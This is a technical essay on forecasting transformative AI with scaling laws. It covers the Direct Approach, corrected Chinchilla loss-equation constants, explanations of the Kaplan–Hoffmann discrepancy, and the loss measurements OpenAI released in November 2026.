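Besides the uncertainty in α, the long-horizon anchor may be wrong to assume a power law at all. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted power laws to reinforcement learning and tested them on larger runs. Average scores did not extrapolate, but a rating similar to the one used for chess players did. The paper argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. If so, the anchor assumes a power law in the kind of training where the evidence for one is weakest, and a more precise estimate of α from text prediction would not fix this.

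## 2023: forecasting directly from the loss curve

Cotra's report also considers a simpler method, rating how impressive AI systems are and extrapolating the trend. She set it aside because it was unclear what to measure. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed using a language model's loss. Their method, the Direct Approach, extrapolates a fitted scaling law to the point where an expert could no longer tell the model's writing from a person's. Instead of an estimate of the brain's computation and a horizon length, it needs two quantities that nobody has measured. It also uses the reciprocals of the scaling exponents, which makes the forecast more sensitive to them.

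The premise is that an AI is competent at a task if its work can't be distinguished from a human expert's. If an AI's scientific papers had faults that a scientist's papers lack, a good judge could use those faults to tell them apart. Suppose a chess grandmaster has to watch 250 moves, on average, before reliably telling a program from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. The converse doesn't hold, since a program can play superb Go in a style that is clearly not human.

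The relevant task for the forecast is writing scientific papers, because Epoch AI considers automating science the most likely way for software alone to transform the economy. Research involves much more than writing, but Barnett argues in the blog post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that a good, honest paper is the end product of the hypotheses, experiments and data collection behind it.

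### From loss to the number of tokens a judge needs

A hypothetical ideal judge knows how probable every next token is, both in human writing and in the AI's. The judge starts with even odds on who wrote a text. If the next token has a probability of 0.5 in human writing and 0.4 in the AI's, seeing it multiplies the odds on a human author by 1.25. The judge keeps reading until the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which is 90% confidence.

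Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each token contributes an amount of evidence. The average amount per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of writing, which equals the model's reducible loss, the part of its loss above the floor.

Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 2.20. The ideal judge reaches the right verdict nine times in ten and the wrong one once, so the evidence gathered by the end averages 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the average length of text required:

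tokens for an ideal judge = 1.76 / reducible loss

The loss gives the average evidence per token only when the judge is reading human text. When the AI wrote the text, the average can be much higher, for example if the AI occasionally produces a phrase that no person would. The forecaster Nuño Sempere similarly suggests in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) that a model might be convincing nearly all the time and still have rare, obvious tells, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures.

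Human judges need more text than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person extracts only a fixed fraction of the evidence in each token, and therefore needs S times as many tokens as the ideal judge. They call S the slowdown factor. They propose measuring it with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure who had written it, with rewards for speed and calibration. The forecast instead bases S on an internal poll at Epoch AI, which had a median of 53. Sempere doubts that S is constant, because people who noticed how slowly they were updating could correct for it.

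### The fitted equation

To get from loss to compute, the Direct Approach uses the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in the third of their three methods:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values are A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. E is the floor on the loss. The second term, A/N^α, is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third, B/D^β, is the penalty for finite training data.

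For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two penalties are 0.083 and 0.163. They add up to a reducible loss of 0.247, at which an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens of Chinchilla's writing to identify it. A person with a slowdown factor of 10 would need about 70 tokens, roughly a tweet, and one with a factor of 50 would need about 360, a few paragraphs. Barnett suggests also using this relation to estimate the slowdown factor, S, from a model's writing. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can stay coherent for a tweet but not a short blog post would put S between 10 and 50.

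The next step is to find the lowest loss for a given compute budget C, which is about 6ND. Increasing N by 1% shrinks the size penalty by α percent, and the matching 1% cut in D raises the data penalty by β percent. At the best division of the budget these two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio, with 45% of the reducible loss coming from model size and 55% from data. It follows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), or as C^0.45 and C^0.55 with the rounded exponents. Putting these back into the equation gives the reducible loss ε at the optimum:

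ε = 1,070 × C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = 1,070 × C^−0.154

Solving for C gives the compute requirement:

C = (1,070/ε)^(1/α + 1/β) = (1,070/ε)^6.5

The two reciprocals are added because both penalties have to shrink together. Cutting the size penalty tenfold takes about 870 times as many parameters (10^(1/0.34)), and cutting the data penalty tenfold takes about 3,700 times as many tokens (10^(1/0.28)). Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises 3.3 million-fold.

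Epoch AI puts the length of an average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens. The reducible loss has to fall to 1.76 × 53 / 5,600, or 0.017, before a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 needs that many tokens. This is about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. At that level, the formula gives 2 × 10^31 FLOP of training compute, for a model with 8 × 10^13 parameters trained on 4 × 10^16 tokens.

Epoch AI's default threshold is stricter than one average paper. It is a distribution, also from an internal poll, with a median of about 21,000 tokens and an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000. At the median, the reducible loss has to fall to 0.0044, which requires about 10^35 FLOP. That is more than 5,000 times the compute required for one average paper, though the text is not quite four times as long.

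### Why small exponents magnify small errors

A change in any factor that determines the target loss is raised to the power of 6.5 in the compute requirement. Halving the target multiplies the requirement by 91, and if judges are 10% quicker than the forecaster assumed, the requirement nearly doubles. For the same reason, loss falls slowly as compute grows. With 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the compute of Grok 4 and nearly 900 times that of Chinchilla, the equation predicts that the ideal judge would need 21 tokens, compared with 7 for Chinchilla.

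The formula also magnifies errors in the exponents, because it uses their reciprocals. Raising β from 0.28 to 0.29 lowers 1/β from 3.57 to 3.45. If the coefficient B is also adjusted so that the equation still gives the same loss for Chinchilla, the compute requirement at the median threshold falls by 0.23 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's formula, a change of 0.01 in the exponent moves the requirement by only 0.05 orders of magnitude when the old and new lines meet at 3.5 billion parameters. A higher exponent in the loss equation lowers the compute requirement, whereas a higher α in Cotra's formula raises it.

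The coefficients matter less than the exponents. Epoch AI's description of its forecasting model gives A as 306 instead of 406, probably a misprint. If the simulation did use 306, the compute requirement would be lower by a factor of 2.3.

A robustness check in the Chinchilla paper supports its advice on how to train a model, but does not determine 1/α + 1/β, the quantity that matters most for the Direct Approach. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4, a collection of web pages, and on computer code from GitHub. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.50 and C^0.53, close to the C^0.49 they had found on their main dataset with the same method. These growth rates depend only on the ratio of α to β. If α and β were both 0.3, the best division between parameters and data would be the same as if both were 0.5, but 1/α + 1/β would be 6.7 instead of 4.

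*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the full equation to the C4 runs, with the two exponents constrained to be equal. Both came out at 0.353, so their reciprocals sum to 5.7. Using all of that fit's values, the median threshold requires 3 × 10^32 FLOP, about 340 times less than with the original values. Both are reasonable fits of the same equation, and the gap between them may come partly from the constraint and partly from the training text.

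The exponents might also change as methods improve. Hoffmann's team points to theoretical results in which each penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of its input, which would make both exponents 0.5, and recommends trying to raise them with future training methods. At 0.5, a tenfold stricter threshold would require 10,000 times the compute instead of 3.3 million times. The Direct Approach represents better algorithms as a multiplier on compute and keeps the exponents at their 2022 values.

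### Trials on the interactive model

Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms in an interactive model with inputs that readers could change. The research group Convergence Analysis tried several settings in 2024 and reported the results in *Now THIS is forecasting*. The default settings gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. The group then changed one judgement at a time. The last column of the table below shows the corresponding change in the median compute requirement, calculated from the formula.

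| Setting | 10th to 90th percentile | Median date | Rise in requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default slowdown factor | 6.6 to 433 | 2033 | none |
| Narrower slowdown factor | 5 to 100 | 2039 | 2.5 orders of magnitude |
| Judges close to ideal | 2 to 5 | 2076 | 8.0 orders of magnitude |
| Threshold ten times stricter | 20,000 to 2.2 million tokens | 2057 | 6.5 orders of magnitude |

A better judge makes the forecast date later, because the AI has to write more convincingly to pass. In the first trial, narrowing the range removed mostly slow judges, which lowered the median slowdown factor from 53 to 22. Narrowing the range around its old centre has little effect. One reader of Barnett's post estimated from ChatGPT's writing that the factor was probably between 25 and 75. When the reader put this range into an earlier version of the model, the median forecast moved from about 2041 to about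 2042.

Larger increases in the requirement delay the date more than proportionally. The rise of 2.5 orders of magnitude delayed it by six years, or 2.4 years per order of magnitude, while the rise of 8 delayed it by 43 years, or 5.4 per order of magnitude. The later orders of magnitude take longer because growth in the model slows once spending reaches its assumed share of world output and algorithms approach an assumed limit. Lowering the requirement brings the date forward very little, because the model takes into account that training runs of about 10^25 FLOP have not produced transformative AI. The earliest median the group could obtain was 2025.

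Convergence Analysis found none of these settings wildly implausible. No one had measured the slowdown factor, so a forecaster could have defended a median of either 2039 or 2076.

### Judgement inputs and fitted inputs

Epoch AI also treated the fitted exponents α and β as uncertain, giving each a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. It gave the coefficients A and B distributions with a standard deviation of 25. The next table shows how many orders of magnitude the requirement changes when one input moves from one end of its 80% interval to the other and the rest stay at their central values.

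| Input | 80% interval | Spread if the equation still matches Chinchilla | Spread if the coefficient stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens | 13 | 13 |
| Slowdown factor | 6.6 to 433 | 12 | 12 |
| β (data) | 0.22 to 0.34 | 3 | 9 |
| α (parameters) | 0.28 to 0.40 | 2 | 6 |

Each of the two judgements adds about four times as much spread as the more important exponent does, if the coefficient changes with the exponent. This agrees with Barnett and Besiroglu, who thought the threshold was probably a larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law.

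If the simulation draws each of the four numbers separately, as its description implies, the last column is closer to what it does, and most of the extra spread is an artefact. With B fixed, raising β by one standard deviation to 0.33 would lower the data penalty for Chinchilla from 0.16 to 0.04, and lowering β to 0.23 would raise the penalty to 0.66. With either value, the equation would fit the original training runs poorly. The simulation therefore treats the exponents as nearly as uncertain as the judgements, although the data exclude many of the combinations it draws.

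The effect of the judgements, including the guess about human judges, also depends on the scaling exponents. The slowdown factor and the threshold matter so much only because the equation raises them to the power 6.5. With the exponents from the C4 fit, a tenfold stricter threshold raises the compute requirement by 5.7 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. Other inputs also change the forecast. A later refit of the loss equation brings it forward, and according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, other forecasters' growth assumptions move the median from 2036 to 2052 or 2065.

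### An upper bound, on conditions

Barnett and Besiroglu present the compute requirement as an upper bound. Imitating scientists almost perfectly would be enough to automate their work, but developers may find a method that needs less compute, just as chess programs surpassed grandmasters without copying them. Barnett's central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound.

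Comparing a bound directly with available compute does not give a most likely date, so in July 2023 Epoch AI added a correction to the interactive model. It shrinks the distance between 10^25 FLOP and the requirement, measured in orders of magnitude, by two sevenths. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. The correction is another judgement, and here it removes nearly three orders of magnitude, about as much as varying β across its 80% interval changes the requirement. It also reduces every rise in the requirement in the trials above by two sevenths.

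Epoch AI describes the method as "a theoretical framework that can hopefully inform AI timelines", and warns that the model's output is not its authors' overall view. Barnett wrote that the approach would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, though he expected it to improve on biological anchors. An advantage of the approach was that researchers could test it on simpler tasks, by calculating the compute needed for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess or Go and comparing the result with the compute actually used.

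Sempere liked the approach but suggested describing it more carefully as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. If the conditions fail, the true requirement can be higher than the bound.

One condition is that a law fitted to internet text also holds for science. The floor and the exponents could differ for scientific papers, and Barnett said he had no data on this. The average loss on mixed text could also keep falling because the model was getting better at predicting text other than scientific papers. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* pointed out that AI laboratories had probably already trained on all the papers they could find, so more data might lower the average loss but do little to improve predictions of scientific text.

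Other readers questioned whether predicting papers amounts to doing research. An important new paper goes beyond earlier papers, so a model that matched the existing literature perfectly might only restate what scientists already know. Barnett replied that language models could already write original poems, which suggests that they learn how to produce such work as well as what it looks like. This is some evidence against the objection, but it is limited because a poem, unlike a research paper, does not have to be true. Barnett largely accepted another reader's point that most science requires observing the world, and agreed that it was questionable to assume that a model that reasons well on paper would soon lead to transformative AI.

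Because loss is an inexact guide to ability, Barnett thought that forecasters might eventually need benchmark results instead. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in the training budget when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. A forecaster could use such a law without a judge or a slowdown factor, but would have to decide which test score counts as transformative.

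The most serious condition is that the equation holds far outside the range of the data used to fit it. The nine fixed compute budgets in the Chinchilla experiments ran from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a range of less than three orders of magnitude. The median threshold is more than thirteen orders of magnitude above the largest of them. The effective range of the data is even narrower, because the equation fitted the low-compute runs poorly and the fitting procedure gave those runs less weight. Even the average-paper threshold would also require about 30,000 times as many training tokens as Chinchilla used.

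When the curve is extrapolated that far, its floor, E, matters as much as its slope. The calculation assumes that E is the true unpredictability of human text, so a large enough model could come arbitrarily close to human writing. A commenter objected that E is only the limit for one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset. Barnett replied that E should equal the true unpredictability for a broad enough class of models, but conceded that there were reasons to doubt this for real models, such as the limited amount of text they can take in at once.

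A very small gap would break the bound. The paper gives E to two decimal places, while the median threshold requires a reducible loss of 0.0044. If the best possible transformer stayed 0.01 above the true floor, a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would identify it after about 9,300 tokens on average. The model could go undetected for the length of an ordinary paper, but no amount of compute would get it to the median threshold of 21,000 tokens.

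## 2024 to 2026: refitting the loss exponents

The Direct Approach took every constant in its loss equation from the Chinchilla paper. A year later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reported that those constants fit DeepMind's own experiments poorly. Barnett, who had devised the Direct Approach with Besiroglu, was also a co-author. The corrected constants make the compute requirement at the Direct Approach's median threshold about 400 times lower.

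### Reading the data off a figure

The team did not have DeepMind's raw results, so they recovered them from a chart in the paper. The chart is a vector graphic whose file stores each point's position and colour. They used the position to work out a model's size and training compute, and the colour to work out its loss to within about 0.01, because the colour scale has only 256 shades. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 training runs.

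They then fitted the same equation, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, using Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure. They left out five runs that the equation could not match. To estimate standard errors, they refitted the equation to 4,000 random resamples of the data. The table gives the constants, with standard errors in brackets.

| Constant | Original fit, unrounded | Refit to 240 runs | Refit to all 245 runs |
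|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |

α hardly moved. The data exponent, β, rose by 0.08 and the floor, E, by 0.12, and both changes are far too large to be chance. B grew fivefold, but because a higher B can offset a higher β, its standard error is so large that the change is not statistically significant.

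Two mistakes had distorted the original fit. First, the paper printed β as 0.28, although comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 10^11 training tokens, that rounding alone inflates the data penalty by about 13%. Second, DeepMind's researchers had averaged the error over the training runs instead of summing it. This made the numbers so small that the optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

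The early stop also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent relating optimal model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu's team found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, matching the published precision would take about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the 240 that Besiroglu's team used, whereas DeepMind probably used fewer than 500.

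The original equation was also inconsistent with the model it was meant to justify. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, it implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The optimum is very sensitive to rounding. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the unrounded constants give 59 tokens per parameter and the printed ones give 93. The refit gives 18, which is consistent with Chinchilla and with the original paper's other two methods.

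The refit also removes a discrepancy in the biological anchors calculation. For a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the original equation implied about 8.5 × 10^16 training tokens, 13 times the figure from the training-curve method. The refit implies 3.7 × 10^15, a little over half the training-curve figure. In Cotra's terms, the equation's α falls from 1.17 to 0.95, so all three of DeepMind's methods now support a value near 1.

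The extrapolation is still imprecise despite the agreement. Even at 10^26 FLOP, the refit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The standard error of the loss floor, 0.03, is nearly seven times the reducible loss of 0.0044 that the Direct Approach requires at its median threshold.

### From new constants to a new compute requirement

The sum 1/α + 1/β, the power in the Direct Approach's formula for compute, was 6.5 with the printed exponents and is 5.6 with the refitted ones. The best reducible loss for a given budget becomes

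ε = 2,710 × C^−0.178

and the requirement at the median threshold falls from about 10^35 FLOP to 2.8 × 10^32, or by 2.6 orders of magnitude. For a text as long as one average scientific paper, it falls from 2 × 10^31 to 1.7 × 10^29. That is about 340 times the compute of Grok 4, before any allowance for better algorithms.

Updating only the exponents would have overstated the change. With the old A and B, the new exponents lower the median requirement by 4.7 orders of magnitude. Raising A and B to their new values then adds back 2.1 orders of magnitude, nearly all of it from B.

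Both equations predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 in the original and 1.97 in the refit. But the refit has a higher floor, the part of the loss due to the unpredictability of the text, so the reducible part is 0.157 instead of 0.247. Chinchilla was therefore already closer to human writing than the original equation implied, and an ideal judge would need 11 tokens instead of 7 to identify it. This shorter distance accounts for about 1.2 of the 2.6 orders of magnitude, and the steeper curve beyond Chinchilla accounts for the other 1.4.

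How well an equation fits its data is a poor guide to the error in its forecast. Restoring the digits lost to rounding closes 87% of the gap in log-likelihood (a standard measure of fit) between the printed constants and the refit, but lowers the compute requirement by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. The rest of the correction is barely visible on a plot of the errors, yet it moves the requirement by another 2.3 orders of magnitude.

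Including the five excluded runs, which make up two per cent of the data, raises β to 0.452, lowers the sum of the reciprocals to 5.1 and reduces the median requirement by another 1.3 orders of magnitude, to 1.3 × 10^31 FLOP. That shift is half as large as the one from all the other corrections together. The five runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, below 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute, for unknown reasons.

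There is a good case for leaving the five out. The forecast concerns networks trained on plenty of data, and the equation fails for networks trained on almost none. With the five included, the standard error of B is five times B itself, so the fit barely constrains the data term. The paper's results for this version are also inconsistent. It gives the exponent for model size as 0.512, but its α and β imply 0.567.

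### The rerun of Epoch AI's notebook

Convergence Analysis calculated a new forecast date in May 2024, using Epoch AI's published Python notebook because the interactive model had no setting for the scaling-law constants. The replication paper does not include a new forecast date.

| Output of the notebook | Original constants | Refit to 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of transformative AI | 2054 | 2044 |
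| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |
| Median compute requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |

The notebook rounds its compute requirements to the nearest order of magnitude, and they fall by roughly as much as the formula predicts. A target that needs 10^36 FLOP under the printed constants needs about 2 × 10^33 under the refit.

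The change of two or three orders of magnitude moved the notebook's median by ten years because the median falls in the middle of the century, when the assumed growth in spending and efficiency has slowed and each order of magnitude takes several years. If effective compute grew tenfold annually, the same change would add up to only two or three years. The same revision of the exponents would therefore have moved a more optimistic forecast much less.

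With the original constants, the interactive model's median was 2033 and the notebook's was 2054. This 21-year gap between two versions of one model is twice the effect of the refit. Convergence Analysis suspected that the two versions used different ranges for the slowdown factor and the threshold, and different ways of generating the distribution of requirements. It warned readers not to treat 2044 as an updated Direct Approach forecast. In the interactive model, the refit would probably have brought the median forward by less than eight years, since no setting that Convergence Analysis tried gave a median before 2025.

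The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The steeper curve and the higher floor both lower the requirement, regardless of the judge or threshold. Convergence Analysis also ran the notebook with the five outliers included, and the dates became much earlier still.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The replication settled a disagreement among DeepMind's three methods, but it did not explain why Kaplan's exponent for the best model size was 0.73 while DeepMind's was about 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed this older discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites two 2024 studies that tried to resolve it, by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song. Both studies point to other causes.

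Pearce and Song trace most of the gap to how the 2020 study counted parameters. A language model begins with an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan's team left this table out when counting both parameters and compute. That makes little difference in a large network, but the table can hold most of the parameters in a small one.

Two networks built like OpenAI's GPT-2, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, show the effect of leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count. The smaller has 4 layers and a width of 256, which gives it 3 million parameters outside the table and 13 million inside. The larger has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, with 1.5 billion outside and 80 million inside. Adding 1% to the counted parameters enlarges the small network by only about 0.5%, but the large network by nearly 1%. A given percentage increase in counted size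 therefore helps small networks less, so it is best to put more of a small compute budget into data. This effect fades as networks grow, so the best counted size rises faster with compute than it would if the table were included.

Putting these two networks into the refitted loss equation gives an apparent exponent of 0.72, almost exactly the 0.73 that Kaplan's team published. The match is partly luck, because the result depends on the range of network sizes. If the smaller network has 85 million counted parameters instead of 3 million, the exponent is about 0.6. For very large networks, it approaches the refit's value of 0.51.

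Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets, then corrected three causes of its disagreement with Chinchilla, one at a time. The first was leaving out the compute used by the network's last layer, which the 2020 study also did. Like the embedding table, this layer matters most in small models. The second was the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. It was the same length for every model, which was too long for the small ones. The third was that the optimiser's settings were not tuned to each model's size. With all three corrected, their exponent agreed with Chinchilla's. They also found that this agreement did not depend on carefully matching the learning-rate decay to each run, contrary to Hoffmann's explanation.

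So 0.73 was the slope of a curve over the range of small networks, and the slope changes outside that range. A forecaster who extended it to 3 × 10^14 parameters would have estimated 4.7 × 10^12 training tokens, about 1,300 times fewer than the 6.3 × 10^15 on the Chinchilla line. That error shifts the forecast by about three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by five to six years if it grows 3.6-fold. The quality of the 2020 fit would not have revealed the error, because the power law described the small networks well.

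### Fitting choices, training text and architecture

Later work has mostly supported the Chinchilla recipe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the original analysis in several ways and concluded that the recipe's advice on dividing compute was robust. Neither this result nor the Chinchilla paper's own robustness check determines the value of 1/α + 1/β, on which the Direct Approach depends.

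*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found differences in the form of the equation, the training setup, the evaluation and the curve fitting, any of which could change the conclusions. It tested these choices on both existing models and newly trained ones, and found that the results changed easily. Many of the papers omitted details needed to reproduce their fits. The survey includes a checklist for reporting these details, but says that no known set of steps guarantees a good fit.

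The data exponent may not even be fixed. For *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They found that the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model, which the Chinchilla equation does not allow for. In their own equation, Farseer, both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term change with the number of parameters, so there is no single β to put into the date calculation.

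On models outside the range used for fitting, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla form. The largest of these models had 25.1 billion parameters. The improvement is clear for planning a training run, but the error would still be too large for the Direct Approach, because 0.5% of a loss near 1.8 is 0.009, twice the reducible loss that the median threshold allows.

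Farseer also implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute, and that 20 is right only for budgets of about 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP. This agrees with the slight bend that Hoffmann's team saw in their largest runs. It conflicts with the refit, in which the ratio falls slowly, from 18 at Chinchilla's budget to about 12 for a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters. If Farseer is right, Cotra's α should be above 1 at large scale and her compute requirement higher. Li and colleagues' result is based on more and larger models, but their largest is still four orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's network.

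*Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that keeps Chinchilla's exponents but links model size and data, as the 2020 equation did. Fitted to an L-shaped subset of the Farseer runs, the law had about a sixth of the Chinchilla form's error far outside the fitted range. When both equations were fitted to the full grid, their errors were nearly equal, and the Chinchilla form did better in a variant of that test. Which law extrapolates best therefore depends partly on which runs a laboratory can afford, and forecasters have no runs near the scale that concerns them.

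The training text also matters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that data and parameters should grow roughly in proportion, but that better text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years. They found that at a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

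They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text is misleading when the training text varies. A model whose training data resemble the test text will have a lower loss without being generally more capable. For the same reason, a forecaster cannot tell from the two multipliers whether better data steepened the curve or only shifted it. A shift gives the same multiplier at every compute budget, while a steeper slope gives a multiplier that grows with compute.

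A new architecture can change the scaling exponent. Before transformers, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute, which is consistent with transformers having a larger scaling exponent. A fit to LSTM results could not have predicted this. A future architecture might likewise improve faster with compute than today's exponents predict.

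### The spread of fits in years

The next table applies several published fits of the Chinchilla equation to the median threshold of 21,000 tokens with a slowdown factor of 53. The last two columns show how much earlier effective compute would meet the requirement than with the printed constants, assuming it grows at a steady rate.

| Fit | α | β | 1/α + 1/β | Compute requirement (FLOP) | Earlier at tenfold growth | Earlier at 3.6-fold growth |
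|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 6.5 | 1.1 × 10^35 | – | – |
| The same, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 6.5 | 5.9 × 10^34 | 0.3 years | 0.5 years |
| C4 web pages, equal exponents | 0.353 | 0.353 | 5.7 | 3 × 10^32 | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 5.6 | 2.8 × 10^32 | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs | 0.345 | 0.452 | 5.1 | 1.3 × 10^31 | 3.9 years | 7.1 years |

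The whole spread is 3.9 orders of magnitude, about a third of the spread from either of the method's two judgement inputs, the threshold and the slowdown factor. Each of those inputs covers 12 or 13 orders of magnitude over its 80% interval. The C4 fit and the refit to 240 runs give nearly the same result, although they use different training runs on different text. This is some reason to trust a sum near 5.6 more than the original 6.5, but the C4 fit forced its two exponents to be equal, and all the runs came from one laboratory.

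The table also leaves out some uncertainty, because every row assumes the same form of equation, and Li and colleagues found that another form extrapolated better. The median threshold is more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the Chinchilla runs, even with the refit.

### The loss records of November 2026

All these fits use models that are small by the standards of 2026. Leading developers seldom publish the loss of their largest models, so outsiders could not check whether the curves still held. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released measurements for the company's base models since GPT-3.5, as a step towards shared safety limits based on loss. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, which measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to these measurements, leaving out an internal model. The second line, which starts in February 2026, falls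 by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as the first, which falls by 0.022.

On those lines, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with 0.07 in the three years before it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being released almost three years apart. The improvement in OpenAI's products over that period must have come almost entirely from later stages of training. The base models improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and their loss had dropped by a large amount by GPT-6.2.

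A forecaster might be tempted to read this as a new, higher scaling exponent. But the slope depends on both the scaling exponent for compute, s (0.178 in the refit), and the yearly growth factor of effective compute, g:

yearly fall in loss = reducible loss × s × ln g

If s and g are constant, the loss falls by less each year as it approaches its floor. In the record, it falls by more each year, so s, g or the measurement must have changed. The curve gives only the product of s and ln g, and even that requires knowing the floor for OpenAI's test text.

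Ordinary values of s and g rule out some explanations. If the exponent stayed the same, ln g rose about 7.1-fold, so the new g is the old g raised to the power 7.1. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow 13 million-fold a year. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold a year, which is possible for a short time. If instead the growth rate stayed the same and the exponent had been 0.178, the exponent would now be about 1.3, several times higher than any of the fits above. The simplest explanation that fits both the record and ordinary scaling laws is that OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled before 2026.

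*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum user gw, gives a history of this kind. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then catch up on compute as well. Five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so there was time for more than one increase in scale. gw does not claim to be certain of this history, but considers it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

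If the break marks a lasting change, forecasts should extrapolate the slope of 0.156 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole record, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide, and the recent pace will end once the backlog is cleared. Nine months of data from one company are not enough to tell which reading is right, but the catch-up reading requires no new scaling law and fits what OpenAI has said about its own models.

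Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be an artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but says the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. That could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat, but it could not have produced the fall in 2026.

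The test text is OpenAI's own code. Raschka (2026) mentions in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix, among other things. A larger share would lower the loss on this test more than on other text. The Direct Approach requires the loss curve for scientific writing, and a steeper decline on code does not establish that the loss on scientific writing also falls more steeply.

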